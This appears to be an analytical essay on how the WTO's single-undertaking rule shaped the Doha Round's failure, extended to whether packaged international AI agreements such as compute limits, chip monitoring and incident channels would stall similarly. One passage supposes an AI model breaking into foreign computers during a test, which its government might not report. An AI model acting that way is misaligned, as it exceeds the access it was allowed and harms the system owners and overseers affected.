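They could do this because the largest user no longer wanted much in return. Separate negotiation produced nothing comparable on domestic subsidies and farm tariffs, where governments still expected a concession in return for each one they made. The ministers noted in Nairobi that members had made much less progress on agriculture and the other central subjects. The decision they adopted there on the special safeguard led only to more talks.

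### Half an agreement on fisheries

Negotiations on fisheries subsidies began in 2001 as part of the Doha Round, and members agreed on a first set of rules at a ministerial conference in Geneva in June 2022. The rules prohibit subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing stocks that are already overfished, among others. To reach agreement, ministers dropped the most contentious part, on subsidies that build up fleets beyond what the fish can sustain.

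The agreement entered into force on 15 September 2025, but it binds only the members that have ratified it. According to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026), 42 members have not ratified it. They make up a quarter of the membership and take almost 20% of the world's sea catch. One of them is Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation, which argues that the proposed second set of rules would violate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

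Members had also tied the two halves together into a new, smaller package. If they do not adopt the missing rules within four years, by 15 September 2029, the first agreement lapses unless the General Council decides otherwise. The clause reassured governments that feared others would settle for the easier half. But a member that dislikes both halves can now end the first by blocking the second, and could also object to an extension.

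Members resumed discussions in the autumn of 2026, after a year's break, in a series of "Fish Weeks" for exchanging ideas. The chairman, Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, expects subsidies for fishing in distant waters to take up much of the negotiations in 2027 and wants members to start working from a text early that year.

### Agreements among some of the members

If one government can hold up 160 others, the others may prefer to go ahead without it. WTO law lets them do so through plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that join them and are listed in Annex 4 of the agreement establishing the WTO. The parties to one of these, the long-standing agreement on government procurement, completed a revision in December 2011, when the Doha agenda was at an impasse.

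But members can add a new agreement to Annex 4 only by consensus, so a country can block an agreement that would not bind it. In 2014 Hoekman considered whether the majority could turn trade facilitation into a plurilateral agreement if India continued to block it, and concluded that India's objection would block that too. Participants can sometimes avoid the problem by adding commitments to their own schedules and extending the benefits to all members under the MFN rule. This works for services, but a tariff schedule has no ready place for a promise to change customs procedures. The remaining option is to sign a treaty outside the WTO, without access to its dispute settlement system.

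Investment facilitation has met this obstacle. It is a narrower successor to one of the Singapore issues that members dropped in 2004, and focuses on making rules and permits clearer for foreign investors. By September 2026, 131 members supported the agreement, including 94 developing economies, 29 of them among the least developed. India, the most persistent objector, says that the agreement would erode the WTO's founding principles and the limits of its functions, and that members need general safeguards before adding any plurilateral agreement.

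The Doha Round helps explain India's position. A member with strong demands on agriculture gains bargaining power when others need its consent to conclude agreements on other subjects. If 131 members can settle investment on their own, they have one less reason to discuss food stocks. But the position weakens India's claim to defend developing countries, because so many of them want the agreement.

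The participants in an agreement on electronic commerce tried to get around the veto. After failing to get consensus to add it to Annex 4, they announced interim arrangements in March 2026 to apply it among themselves. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) lists 67 participants in July, about 40% of the membership; a count in September gave 72 signatories. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to receive and record governments' ratifications as the depositary. The plan also included a committee and help from the WTO's staff, including in disputes.

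At the General Council on 14–15 July, several members asked what authority the participants had for this. Pakistan said it did not object to the agreement's content, but that nobody had consulted the other members about using the WTO's institutions. India asked for the institutional basis of the arrangements "in the absence of consensus". Even the United States and Brazil, which normally accept plurilateral work, wanted the legal position clarified, and the United States said this was not a WTO agreement. Singapore and China defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed her to act as depositary and that no WTO rule prevented it, but she urged the participants to settle the matter with the other members. The participants circulated written answers to India's questions on 24 September.

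The participants can still trade under common digital rules, but the objectors are contesting whether they can use the WTO's name, staff and dispute procedures for those rules. The objectors have less power than India had over trade facilitation in 2014, when its objection kept the whole agreement from taking effect.

### Yaoundé and the talks on reform

Ministers met again in Yaoundé, Cameroon, at the end of March 2026. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), which Wolfe co-wrote, reports that almost the only substantive decision before them was whether to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded films and software. They could not agree, and a day of discussion on reforming the WTO also ended without a meaningful result.

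The Cameroonian trade minister, Luc Magloire Mbarga Atangana, who chaired the conference, said at the time that members had run out of time. Six months later Cameroon was more candid, telling other members that at this conference and the three before it, most ministers had left after about two days, before the decision-making began. Ministers also left during the second week of the July 2008 Geneva meeting, but those from the largest economies stayed to the end.

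India hinted in Yaoundé that it might relax its opposition to plurilateral agreements, and on 16 September it circulated "guiding principles" for safeguards that would govern them. A few days earlier, at a summit in New Delhi, India, China and the other BRICS countries had called for "appropriate pathways" to bring such agreements into the WTO. According to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026), specialists disagree about whether India has softened its position or only wants to appear more conciliatory. India had repeated its hard line as recently as December 2025, and its new paper leaves members to negotiate the actual safeguards.

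They may have to do so as part of a larger bargain. India submitted its paper to the talks on WTO reform, which since June have had four tracks: decision-making, foundational questions such as non-discrimination, development, and a "level playing field" in subsidies and industrial policy. If members insist on settling all four together, the investment agreement will have to wait for a compromise on Chinese subsidies or on which countries still deserve special treatment. Nobody has imposed a single undertaking on the reform talks, but any member could create one by withholding its consent, as India did in 2014.

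Members finished negotiating trade facilitation and export subsidies once they stopped waiting for the rest of the agenda, so the package rule had been an obstacle for those subjects. But they were among the easiest on the list, and their success is weak evidence of how farm tariffs would have fared on their own. Each member also kept its veto under the new method. Governments used it to attach new demands to the small package of 2011, to tie trade facilitation to food stocks, and to block the WTO from adopting agreements that they had no intention of joining.

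Few governments want to give up that veto. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds broad agreement on preserving consensus but little on the details of reform. In October members discussed papers from China, India and the United Kingdom on plurilateral agreements and on flexibility for countries with different capacities (WTO, 2026). They were still debating how to organise the discussion. One expert found the latest progress reports "soul destroying", according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

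On 30 November 2026 Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area, and asked them to use 2027 to prepare for the next ministerial conference in 2028. According to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026), the chairman of the farm talks plans to hold the first meeting of 2027 on 25 January. He has scheduled special sessions alongside it on public food stocks and on the special safeguard mechanism, the issue over which ministers broke off talks in 2008.

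## How much of the failure the single undertaking explains

In December 2009, trade ministers from rich and poor countries complained in Geneva that they had to wait for a complete Doha deal before they could benefit from its least controversial parts. *Some Thoughts on "Single Undertakings"* (2009), a post on a trade law blog, quotes a news report of calls to break the round up into "mini-deals". Trade specialists had already argued for years about whether the single undertaking, which the ministers blamed, was really the problem.

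### The case against the rule

According to Evenett's *The Doha Round Impasse* (2013), the American economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott called the single undertaking the "fatal flaw" of the round. Critics say the rule made the agenda too large for anyone to understand and let an objection to one subject hold up all the others. They point to three agreements that members concluded without a round in the late 1990s, on telecommunications, financial services and information technology.

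Levy (2010), in *Alternatives to consensus at the WTO*, adds that the single undertaking had worked only because of a "one-time trick", the threat to leave reluctant countries outside the new WTO. Patel quotes Luis de la Calle, who told a WTO symposium as early as April 2002 that members would gradually erode the rule and negotiate different subjects at different speeds.

Critics differ on how much weight to give the rule. The French economist Patrick Messerlin wanted to loosen it considerably and limit each round to opening markets, according to a summary on VoxEU. But Martin and Messerlin (2007), in *Why is it so difficult?*, judged that the WTO had coped "reasonably well" with its growing membership, its complex agreements and its "mediaeval" way of making decisions. They put more blame on rich countries having few industrial tariff cuts left to offer. Pauwelyn (2026), in *A framework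 for WTO reform*, says governments are caught in the "straitjacket" of the single package, but also blames their insistence on a veto.

### Agreements by critical mass

If the package is the problem, members could let those who want an agreement conclude it without the others. The Warwick Commission, a panel convened by the University of Warwick, presents the best-developed version of this idea in *The Management of Global Trade* (2007).

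The panel first considered voting. Under one scheme, a decision would have passed if a minimum number of countries supported it and they accounted for a set share of world trade or income. The panel rejected this because governments would struggle to agree on the thresholds, every vote would override some members, and voting went against the WTO's habits. Levy asks what a vote would have changed in July 2008. If the majority had to include India and China, the result would have been the same. If it did not, someone would have had to persuade the Indian parliament to pass laws that India had voted against.

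The Commission saw merit in keeping the single undertaking as a negotiating rule, because it holds trade-offs together, but wanted to relax the obligation on every member to sign every agreement. A critical mass of members could adopt new rules under seven conditions:

- The rules protect the existing balance of rights or bring a clear global benefit.
- They are binding and enforceable through dispute settlement.
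- Participants extend the benefits to all members, but only participants take on the obligations.
- Members consider who might lose and how to help them.
- No other international forum is clearly more suitable.
- Members pay for the support that developing countries need in order to take part.
- Any member can join later on terms no harder than those of the first participants.

The third condition determines where the method works. If the participants in an agreement on chemicals supply 90% of world exports and abolish their tariffs for everyone, a tenth of the extra sales goes to countries that gave nothing in return, assuming that new sales follow existing market shares. If the participants supply only half, outsiders get half of the extra sales, and the participants' exporters may not think the deal is worth having. Wolfe notes that participants in similar tariff agreements during the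 Uruguay Round accounted for more than 70% of trade in their sectors.

Farm trade does not fit this pattern. American and Australian exporters wanted better access to India and China, so an agreement that those two countries could decline would have been of little use to the exporters. Critical mass removes the veto only of members whose participation the others don't need. The talks of 2006, 2007 and 2008 broke down among four to seven governments, nearly all of them essential to a deal, so the Commission's remedy would probably not have saved the talks.

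The Harvard economist Robert Lawrence proposed a similar "club of clubs" in 2006. As Levy summarises it, every member could attend the negotiations for a new club but none would have to join, and no later round could force the club's rules on members that stayed out. Lawrence also wanted to prevent members from trading concessions in one club for concessions in another. Levy objects that countries that did not intend to join could water down the rules, and that a club on investment might prevent a later worldwide agreement. The ban on trades between clubs is the more serious weakness, because it gives up the gains from linking issues. The Warwick Commission concedes that its own plan would leave fewer opportunities for trade-offs.

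The idea had support among people who knew the system well. UK Parliament's *Developments in EU Trade Policy*, a report of a House of Lords inquiry held during the round, records that Supachai Panitchpakdi, Lamy's predecessor as director-general, thought agreements among some members could work better, although a multilateral solution would always be the first choice. But the Commission did not say who would decide whether a proposal met its seven conditions. It ruled out a vote and expected discussion to settle the question. Under the WTO's usual practice, that means consensus, and India has since blocked consensus to keep the investment agreement out of the WTO.

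### Wolfe's ten questions

Wolfe defended the single undertaking in June 2008, a few weeks before ministers met in Geneva. He asked what the WTO would be like without it and divided the problem into ten questions.

| Question | Wolfe's answer |
|---|---|
| Are rounds needed? | Yes, at least for the hardest questions of market access |
| Does the rule make them longer? | Nobody can tell |
| Is the WTO slower than similar organisations? | No organisation is similar enough to compare |
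| Could members vote instead? | They are unwilling to, and a large member that lost might leave |
| Could critical mass replace the rule? | No, but it can produce parts of a package |
| Do the existing agreements form one package? | Yes, so new partial agreements would be hard to fit in |
| Must new agreements take effect together? | Ideally, because a key partner might otherwise fail to ratify |
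| Does the rule make developing countries harder to accommodate? | It increases their demands for exemptions, but optional codes split the system |
| Could members give up reciprocity? | No, and the rule makes reciprocity easier |
| Would linkage be easier without the rule? | No, the rule gives members a reason to make trades |

Wolfe's main argument is about farm trade. He asks which subject would go first without a package, since farm importers had no reason to open their markets if they could gain nothing on other subjects. His evidence is that the separate farm and services talks of 2000 "went nowhere".

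The farm talks that began in 2000 are limited evidence of how agriculture fares outside a package, because they ran for less than two years before ministers added them to the Doha agenda. The United States and the EU were already pressing for a wider round, so governments that expected to get something in return for farm concessions later had good reason to withhold them. The years since the Nairobi conference of 2015 provide a longer test. Members have been free to negotiate on farm tariffs and domestic subsidies without waiting for a package, but they have agreed on neither. Matthews, an agricultural economist, argued in 2013 that abandoning the round would not make it easier to open farm trade.

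Wolfe also thinks the three agreements of the 1990s are misleading examples. They were unfinished business from the Uruguay Round, so their success did not affect the overall balance of obligations among members. The Warwick Commission regards them as successes but also notes that they covered sectors in which advanced economies saw themselves as net exporters. Wolfe suggests that the agreements may even have harmed the Doha Round. The banks, telephone companies and computer makers that wanted them got them early, and so had less reason to lobby for a package that included farm reform.

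He offers this only as a possibility, and nobody has measured how much lobbying the round lost. But the critics tend not to mention that each popular subject members settle separately leaves them with less to offer in exchange for agreement on the unpopular ones.

The more technical part of the defence concerns reciprocity among many countries. Suppose Brazil wants to sell beef to the EU, the EU wants to sell machinery to India, India wants work visas from the United States, and the United States wants lower industrial tariffs in Brazil. No two of them can make a deal, because in every pair at least one country wants nothing from the other. But all four can gain from a joint deal. Wolfe cites a comparison with drawing names from a hat for holiday gifts, where each person gives to one person and receives from another. He argues that because every member has a different set of important partners,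 settling any one bargain requires settling them all.

The single undertaking makes the exchange in this example possible, but it also lets any of the four participants break it. If Congress refuses the visas, India keeps its machinery tariff, the EU keeps its beef tariff and Brazil keeps its industrial tariffs.

Wolfe also sees the stronger veto the rule gives small members as a point in its favour. According to Patel, Julio Lacarte Muro, a Uruguayan ambassador who chaired one of the Uruguay Round's negotiating groups, thought a package would help developing countries offset concessions in one area with gains in another. The head of the UN's trade and development body was more wary in 1999, warning that the result might again be that "one side has 90 per cent and the other side 10 per cent".

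The events of July 2008 support the warning better than the defence. The four West African cotton countries could have blocked a final package, but they never got to bargain over one.

Wolfe expected in 2008 that the single undertaking would have made the outcome possible, however the round ended. *The WTO Single Undertaking as Negotiating Technique and Constitutive Metaphor* (2009) puts it more cautiously, saying that the rule shapes whether an outcome is possible but does not cause it. His stronger claim, that the WTO could not succeed without the rule as long as members relied on broad reciprocity, has not held up, because members later agreed on customs reform, export subsidies and part of the fisheries rules without a Doha package. It may still be true of farm tariffs, the subject he had most in mind.

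After members had begun to take the package apart and ministers had approved the customs agreement in Bali, Dee (2013) still argued that a return to the single undertaking was the best way to conclude the round.

### Gains too small to fight for

If exporters had wanted the deal enough, they might have pressed their governments to overcome the obstacles. Evenett reports that estimates of the round's value fell as economists obtained better data on existing trade barriers, and fell again for the larger traders once the drafts showed how much each group of members would actually cut.

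He explains the effect with a model of two players, an industrial North and a developing South. Their negotiators can agree only on tariff cuts that both legislatures will ratify. Suppose the North's legislature insists that the South cut its tariffs by at least 1 percentage point plus half of the North's cut, and the South's legislature will accept a cut of at most four-fifths of the North's. If the North cuts by 4 points, the South must cut by at least 3 and will accept up to 3.2, so a deal is possible.

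Now suppose that the North's exports are growing quickly anyway, as they were before 2008. Its legislature sees less need for a deal and asks the South for 2 points plus half of the North's own cut. The North's tariffs are already low, so it can cut them by at most 5 points. In return for a 5-point cut, it needs 4.5 points from the South, which will give only 4. No deal can pass, even with only two countries and one subject.

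In this model the package can make a deal possible again, because the North's legislature may go back to asking for 1 point plus half if the South also opens its services markets. Hufbauer and Schott argued that the slow services talks had reduced rich countries' interest in the round. If so, part of the trouble was that the package contained too little, which is hard to square with their view that the single undertaking was the round's fatal flaw.

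Changes in the world economy also affected the value of the farm and industrial concessions. In *First Diagnose, Then Treat* (2015), Wolfe concludes that shifts in commodity prices and trade flows fatally undermined the round, and gives less weight to the single undertaking, the size of the agenda and the number of members. High crop prices had reduced the value of the American subsidy offer, and many developing countries had already lowered their applied tariffs on their own.

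The rule forced negotiators to exempt many members to get a consensus, but this explains only a small part of why the gains were small. The members exempt from the industrial formula accounted for little of the trade, so exporters lost little by excusing them. The exemptions that angered American manufacturers were those for China, India and Brazil, which would have demanded them in any negotiation.

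### New powers and old legislatures

Before the WTO existed, the United States and the European Community could largely settle a round between themselves and get other countries to go along. By 2003, when they made their joint farm proposal for Cancún, they no longer could. Sauvé, in a paper for a European Parliament workshop, calls the shift to a multipolar world perhaps the most important reason for the WTO's difficulties. De Jonquières (2011) goes further, arguing that procedural changes would not help because new economic powers had eroded American and European dominance and nobody was prepared to lead. The title of Kristen Hopewell's 2016 book, *Breaking the WTO*, attributes the disruption to emerging powers.

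The shift of power explains well why nobody could repeat the closing tactics of the Uruguay Round. It explains less well what happened in July 2008, when Brazil accepted Lamy's compromise and India rejected it. The shift let more governments refuse a deal, but they still needed a reason to refuse. Evenett doubts that either China's entry into the WTO or the differences among developing countries independently caused the impasse.

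Some of the reasons lay in American politics. In Evenett's account, the loss of trade promotion authority in 2007 meant that other countries had to concede more to secure ratification. He suggests that the European Parliament's new power over trade agreements under the Lisbon Treaty may have had the same effect in Europe. Messerlin, in *How Much Further Can the WTO Go?*, describes a more lasting problem, which is that governments in large democracies rely on thin majorities, so even tiny pressure groups can stop farm reform.

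The timing is evidence against giving the lost authority too much weight, since the talks of 2006 and 2007 failed while it was still in force. The congressional leaders who opposed the deal in December 2008 complained that it offered too little market access. Their objection largely supports the explanation that the deal's gains were too small, although a president with a stronger mandate might have overcome their opposition.

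### Too fast or too slow

In *Sprinting During a Marathon* (2010), Wolfe weighs external causes of the Geneva meeting's failure, such as the state of the world economy, against internal ones, such as the meeting's timing and who took part. He concludes that a package with so many issues and 153 members needs time and patience. In *The special safeguard fiasco in the WTO* (2009), he rejects the usual explanation that the breakdown came from a simple conflict of interests between the United States and India, and puts more weight on poor preparation.

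Others thought the round had already taken too long. Evenett cites Stuart Harbinson, a former WTO official, who considered it a tactical mistake to let some of the talks drag on while the original agenda became less and less relevant. Both views can be right, since ministers could have wasted seven years and then rushed through nine days of talks.

Poor preparation is a good explanation of why the talks collapsed over the safeguard on 29 July 2008. But members are still discussing the safeguard in 2026, and poor preparation does not explain why eighteen more years of preparation have failed to produce an agreement.

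### Whose interests the outcome served

Wilkinson's *Back to the future* (2017) treats the round's repeated crises as steps in a struggle over how to govern trade. He thinks it ended in Nairobi with a return to older methods that suited the industrial countries, which could now negotiate new subjects among themselves without a few developing countries blocking them. In his account, developing countries lost their chance to make new agreements depend on correcting old ones, above all in agriculture. He expected very few of them to take part in the new agreements.

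Part of this has come true. Without a package, the United States and the EU no longer have to limit their farm subsidies to get agreements on other subjects, and they have accepted no new limits on domestic support. The American campaign to end the round in 2015 also fits his account.

Other parts of Wilkinson's argument have not held up. Most supporters of the investment agreement are developing economies, and India can still block it because the consensus rule remained after the single undertaking was abandoned. Wilkinson himself says the industrial countries had to accept smaller trade gains. His argument also concerns who benefited from abandoning the round, not why it broke down. American manufacturers wanted access to the Chinese and Indian markets in 2008 and did not get it.

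### The rule in other negotiations

The Uruguay Round succeeded under the single undertaking, so the rule alone is not enough to make a negotiation fail. If it were the main obstacle, talks without it should do much better than talks with it. The table lists the cases.

| Negotiation | Package rule | Result | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy Round, 1964–67 | No | Agreement | 62 participants |
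| Tokyo Round, 1973–79 | For the conduct of talks only | Agreement | Governments could decline the codes |
| Uruguay Round, 1986–94 | Yes | Agreement | Countries that refused risked losing treaty rights |
| Telecoms, finance and technology, 1990s | No | Agreement | Advanced economies were net exporters |
| Farm and services talks, 2000–01 | No | None | A wider round was in prospect |
| Doha Round, from 2001 | Yes | No package | Countries that refused kept their existing rights |
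| Trade facilitation, 2013 | Outside the full Doha package | Agreement | Poorer countries chose their own dates |
| Farm tariffs and domestic subsidies, since 2015 | No | None | Each member kept its veto |

Some negotiations succeeded and others failed, both with the single undertaking and without it. The subject under negotiation is a better guide to the result than the rule. Governments could agree on customs procedures, telephone services and computer parts without a package. On farm tariffs and domestic farm subsidies, the only clear success in the table is the Uruguay Round, in which the United States and the European Community could threaten to go ahead without the others.

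A 2014 issue of Commonwealth Trade Hot Topics suggests that the Uruguay Round, with its universal package, may have been the exception. Four of the six deals before the Tokyo Round were based on limited exchanges of concessions. Wilkinson also regards the Uruguay outcome as unique. If this view is right, the Uruguay Round's success needs more explanation than the Doha Round's failure.

Evenett mentions negotiations outside the WTO that also went badly. The United States and South Africa failed to conclude a free trade agreement, the United States and Switzerland never got beyond initial discussions, and the EU's talks with the South American bloc Mercosur were still unfinished in 2013. No third country could veto any of these. But a free trade agreement is also a package, since it has to cover substantially all trade, so these cases are better evidence about the effect of the number of vetoes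 than about bundling.

### What cannot be separated

Between the Tokyo Round and the Doha Round, the number of participants rose from 102 to more than 150, and the agenda grew from tariffs and optional codes to subjects divided among seven negotiating groups. Every member had to accept every result, and dispute settlement became much harder to escape, so a government risked more by accepting a bad agreement. The large developing countries also became important enough to refuse one. Only two rounds have been fully under the single undertaking, too few for any statistical method to separate its effect from those of the other changes.

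The best test of the single undertaking's effect would remove it while keeping the same members, subjects and consensus rule. The years after 2011 come close, but members separated the easiest subjects first, which makes separation look more effective than it is. The talks that failed in those years may understate its effect, because governments had already spent a decade defending their positions in agriculture and some still hoped to return to the Doha mandate.

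The single undertaking explains much of why the round produced so little for twelve years. It gave governments a reason to hold back customs reform and the end of export subsidies as bargaining chips, though customs reform also had to wait for a text that poorer countries could afford to implement. Small gains and the ability of several large governments to refuse better explain why the main exchange, farm reform for industrial market access, never took place. The single undertaking let those governments accept difficult points provisionally, which made the deal look closer in July 2008 than it was.

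If members had abandoned the single undertaking in 2004, when they dropped three of the Singapore issues, they would probably have reached agreements on customs reform and export subsidies some years earlier. The United States and India would still have disagreed about the safeguard, and there would have been fewer concessions on other issues to persuade either to compromise.

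## Whether all-or-nothing AI agreements would stall in the same way

Governments have not yet negotiated an AI agreement under a rule like the single undertaking. They have mostly worked on one issue at a time, and the proposals to combine issues into a single package come from researchers. We can therefore only infer how such a package would fare from trade talks and the terms of those proposals.

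### What governments have agreed so far

The most formal agreement is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. A state that ratifies it accepts nearly the whole text, because the convention allows almost no reservations. But it excludes national defence, and each party may decide whether to apply the principles directly to private companies or to deal with companies through other measures. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, so a government that dislikes it can stay out without stopping the others.

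The convention's obligations are general. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists it among recent international efforts and reports that many researchers find these efforts insufficient because they often rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

The United Nations has a wider membership but, so far, less to agree on. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), speakers called for closing the digital divide and moving from abstract ethics to concrete measures, and a panel of 40 independent experts presented a report. As Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, the General Assembly created the dialogue as a platform for discussion, and the next session will be in New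 York in May 2027. Governments can discuss every issue there at once because they are not making decisions.

The United States and China have made more specific promises. At a Washington summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump reached eight understandings, listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). One was to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Others dealt with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, Iran's nuclear programme and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The list doesn't make any item conditional on another. The two governments' texts on AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

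Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions.

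Britain's proposal looks more like a package. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to agree in 2027 while it chairs the G20 of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
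- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The announcement does not specify how governments would adopt the Compact or whether they could accept some guardrails without the others. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding.

| | Scope | Who has to agree | When it takes effect |
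|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law; not national defence | Only the states that join | After five ratifications, at least three by Council members |
| UN Global Dialogue | AI governance in general | Nobody, since it is a discussion | Does not apply |
| US–China understandings | Dialogue, incident channel, humans in military decisions | The two governments | No common date |
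| Manchester Compact | Oversight, disclosure, independent checks, beneficial use | Not stated | Not stated |

According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated domestic AI law. If the Compact stalls, that law may be delayed too. Hoekman worried that customs reforms could be delayed in the same way.

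### Drafts that tie more together

Researchers have gone much further than governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty to stop the development of AI much smarter than people at every mental task until it can be made safely. They think this could take decades.

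The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while it trains a model, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the upper limit to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Governments would also restrict research into more capable AI and keep chips from countries that stayed out of the agreement.

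Scher and colleagues propose a large package, but it would not give every member a veto. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. They want to limit how many parties must consent to a change. They also describe a staged version, which begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds the rest as political support grows.

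The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is less drastic. Developers could still train models above a compute threshold, but they would have to pass audits of the model, their information security and their management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments would agree to this procedure now without deciding whether development ever has to stop. A government that doubts the danger might find this easier to sign because it expects never to face a pause. But it would also have to trust the auditors' judgement, and Scholefield and colleagues concede that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities is still immature and cannot certify a model as safe.

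Other proposals offer something in return for restraint. One in their review, by Trager and colleagues (2023), would have an international body certify whole countries according to how well they regulate AI. Certified countries would not import goods made with AI from uncertified ones or sell them specialised chips. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it and help stop dangerous systems from spreading. Some other plans would reserve the most powerful models for a joint international laboratory.

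### Parts that are worth little alone

The Doha Round's subjects depended on each other mainly because governments wanted concessions in return for their own. A cut in the EU's beef tariff, for example, is worth the same to Brazil whether or not India lowers its tariff on machinery. Some parts of an AI agreement also depend on each other for technical reasons.

The provisions in the draft by Scher and colleagues depend on one another. Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training unless they can see what the chips are doing, which requires knowing where the chips are. A register of new chips alone would miss those already sold. The draft also restricts research, because even a perfect count of chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train the same model with fewer operations.

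Suppose two rival governments each value the other's restraint at 10 and their own restraint costs them 6. Without inspections, each thinks there is an even chance that the other will cheat. A bare promise of restraint is then worth

0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1

and both refuse. Inspections cost each of them 2, because foreigners will see sensitive facilities, and bring nothing by themselves. But if inspections cut the chance of cheating to 10%, the two together are worth

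0.9 × 10 − 6 − 2 = +1

and both accept. Neither part would pass alone. Neither government is being paid here for a loss on another subject, as in a trade deal. The gain comes from the combination itself, which was the third of Sebenius's reasons for adding a subject to a negotiation.

The argument applies only to the parts that need each other. An incident channel is useful without a limit on training, and so is a rule requiring developers to disclose what they know about risks. Independent checks would make disclosures more believable, but a government can still learn something from an unchecked report. So only some of the British guardrails gain much from being agreed together, and the promise to build AI for science and medicine gains hardly anything.

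The other reason to bundle issues is to offer countries something in return for accepting limits. Countries without a leading AI company give up little today by accepting them, but they may be giving up a future industry. At the UN dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres called for wider access for the billions of people AI has not reached. Wang and Chen report that Song Haitao, a member of the UN's expert panel, said countries of the Global South lacked the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards. These countries are in much the same position as the poorest WTO members.

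China is a different case because it has leading companies of its own and is short of the best chips. Accepting verified limits in return for more chips looks like a natural exchange. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states in general access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as an inducement. But a government would also need chips to break the limits, so the United States could hardly sell China more of them without inspections. At present the United States is moving the other way. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

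The chips that the United States can offer in a deal may also become less valuable to China. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If he is right on both points, chips give the United States considerable leverage now, but that leverage will shrink each year.

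### Hostages and delay

The incident channel is the clearest example of what bundling could delay. Washington and Beijing agreed to create it in September. Two months later they still disagreed over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If the channel had been part of a package that included chips, it would still have been unresolved. Bessent also separated military decisions from competition, saying that the promise to keep a human involved had "nothing to do with competition".

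But the two governments may have agreed easily because they promised little. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The WTO's 2011 services waiver probably passed because it, too, promised little. Agreement will be harder when officials have to define an incident. If a company's model breaks into foreign computers during a test, that might count, and the company's government might prefer not to report it.

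Negotiating an AI agreement separately would not fully protect it either. In August 2022 China suspended several sets of military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, although the talks were not part of any package deal. A government can interrupt an existing channel to gain leverage on another issue, as India did with trade facilitation in 2014, if the interruption hurts the other side more. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the September summit also dealt with military crisis communications, rare earths and a two-month extension of the trade truce. Any of these could give one side a reason to stop responding on the AI channel.

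Delay would do more damage to an AI agreement than it did to the Doha Round. A tariff cut that took effect in 2015 instead of 2008 would have cost exporters seven years of sales, but it would still have been the same tariff cut. A training limit gets weaker while governments argue about it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. On that trend, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today, the level at which their ban begins, would take

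10^24 / 3^7 ≈ 4.6 × 10^20

after seven years, the time from the launch of the Doha Round to the Geneva meeting. That is below even their threshold for monitoring, so a developer could train the model without telling anyone. The gap between the two thresholds would close in a little over four years. To give the same assurance after two years, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to drop to one.

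The trend is an average, and progress can sometimes jump ahead of it. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Negotiators could therefore find that a number they had nearly settled was obsolete before they signed.

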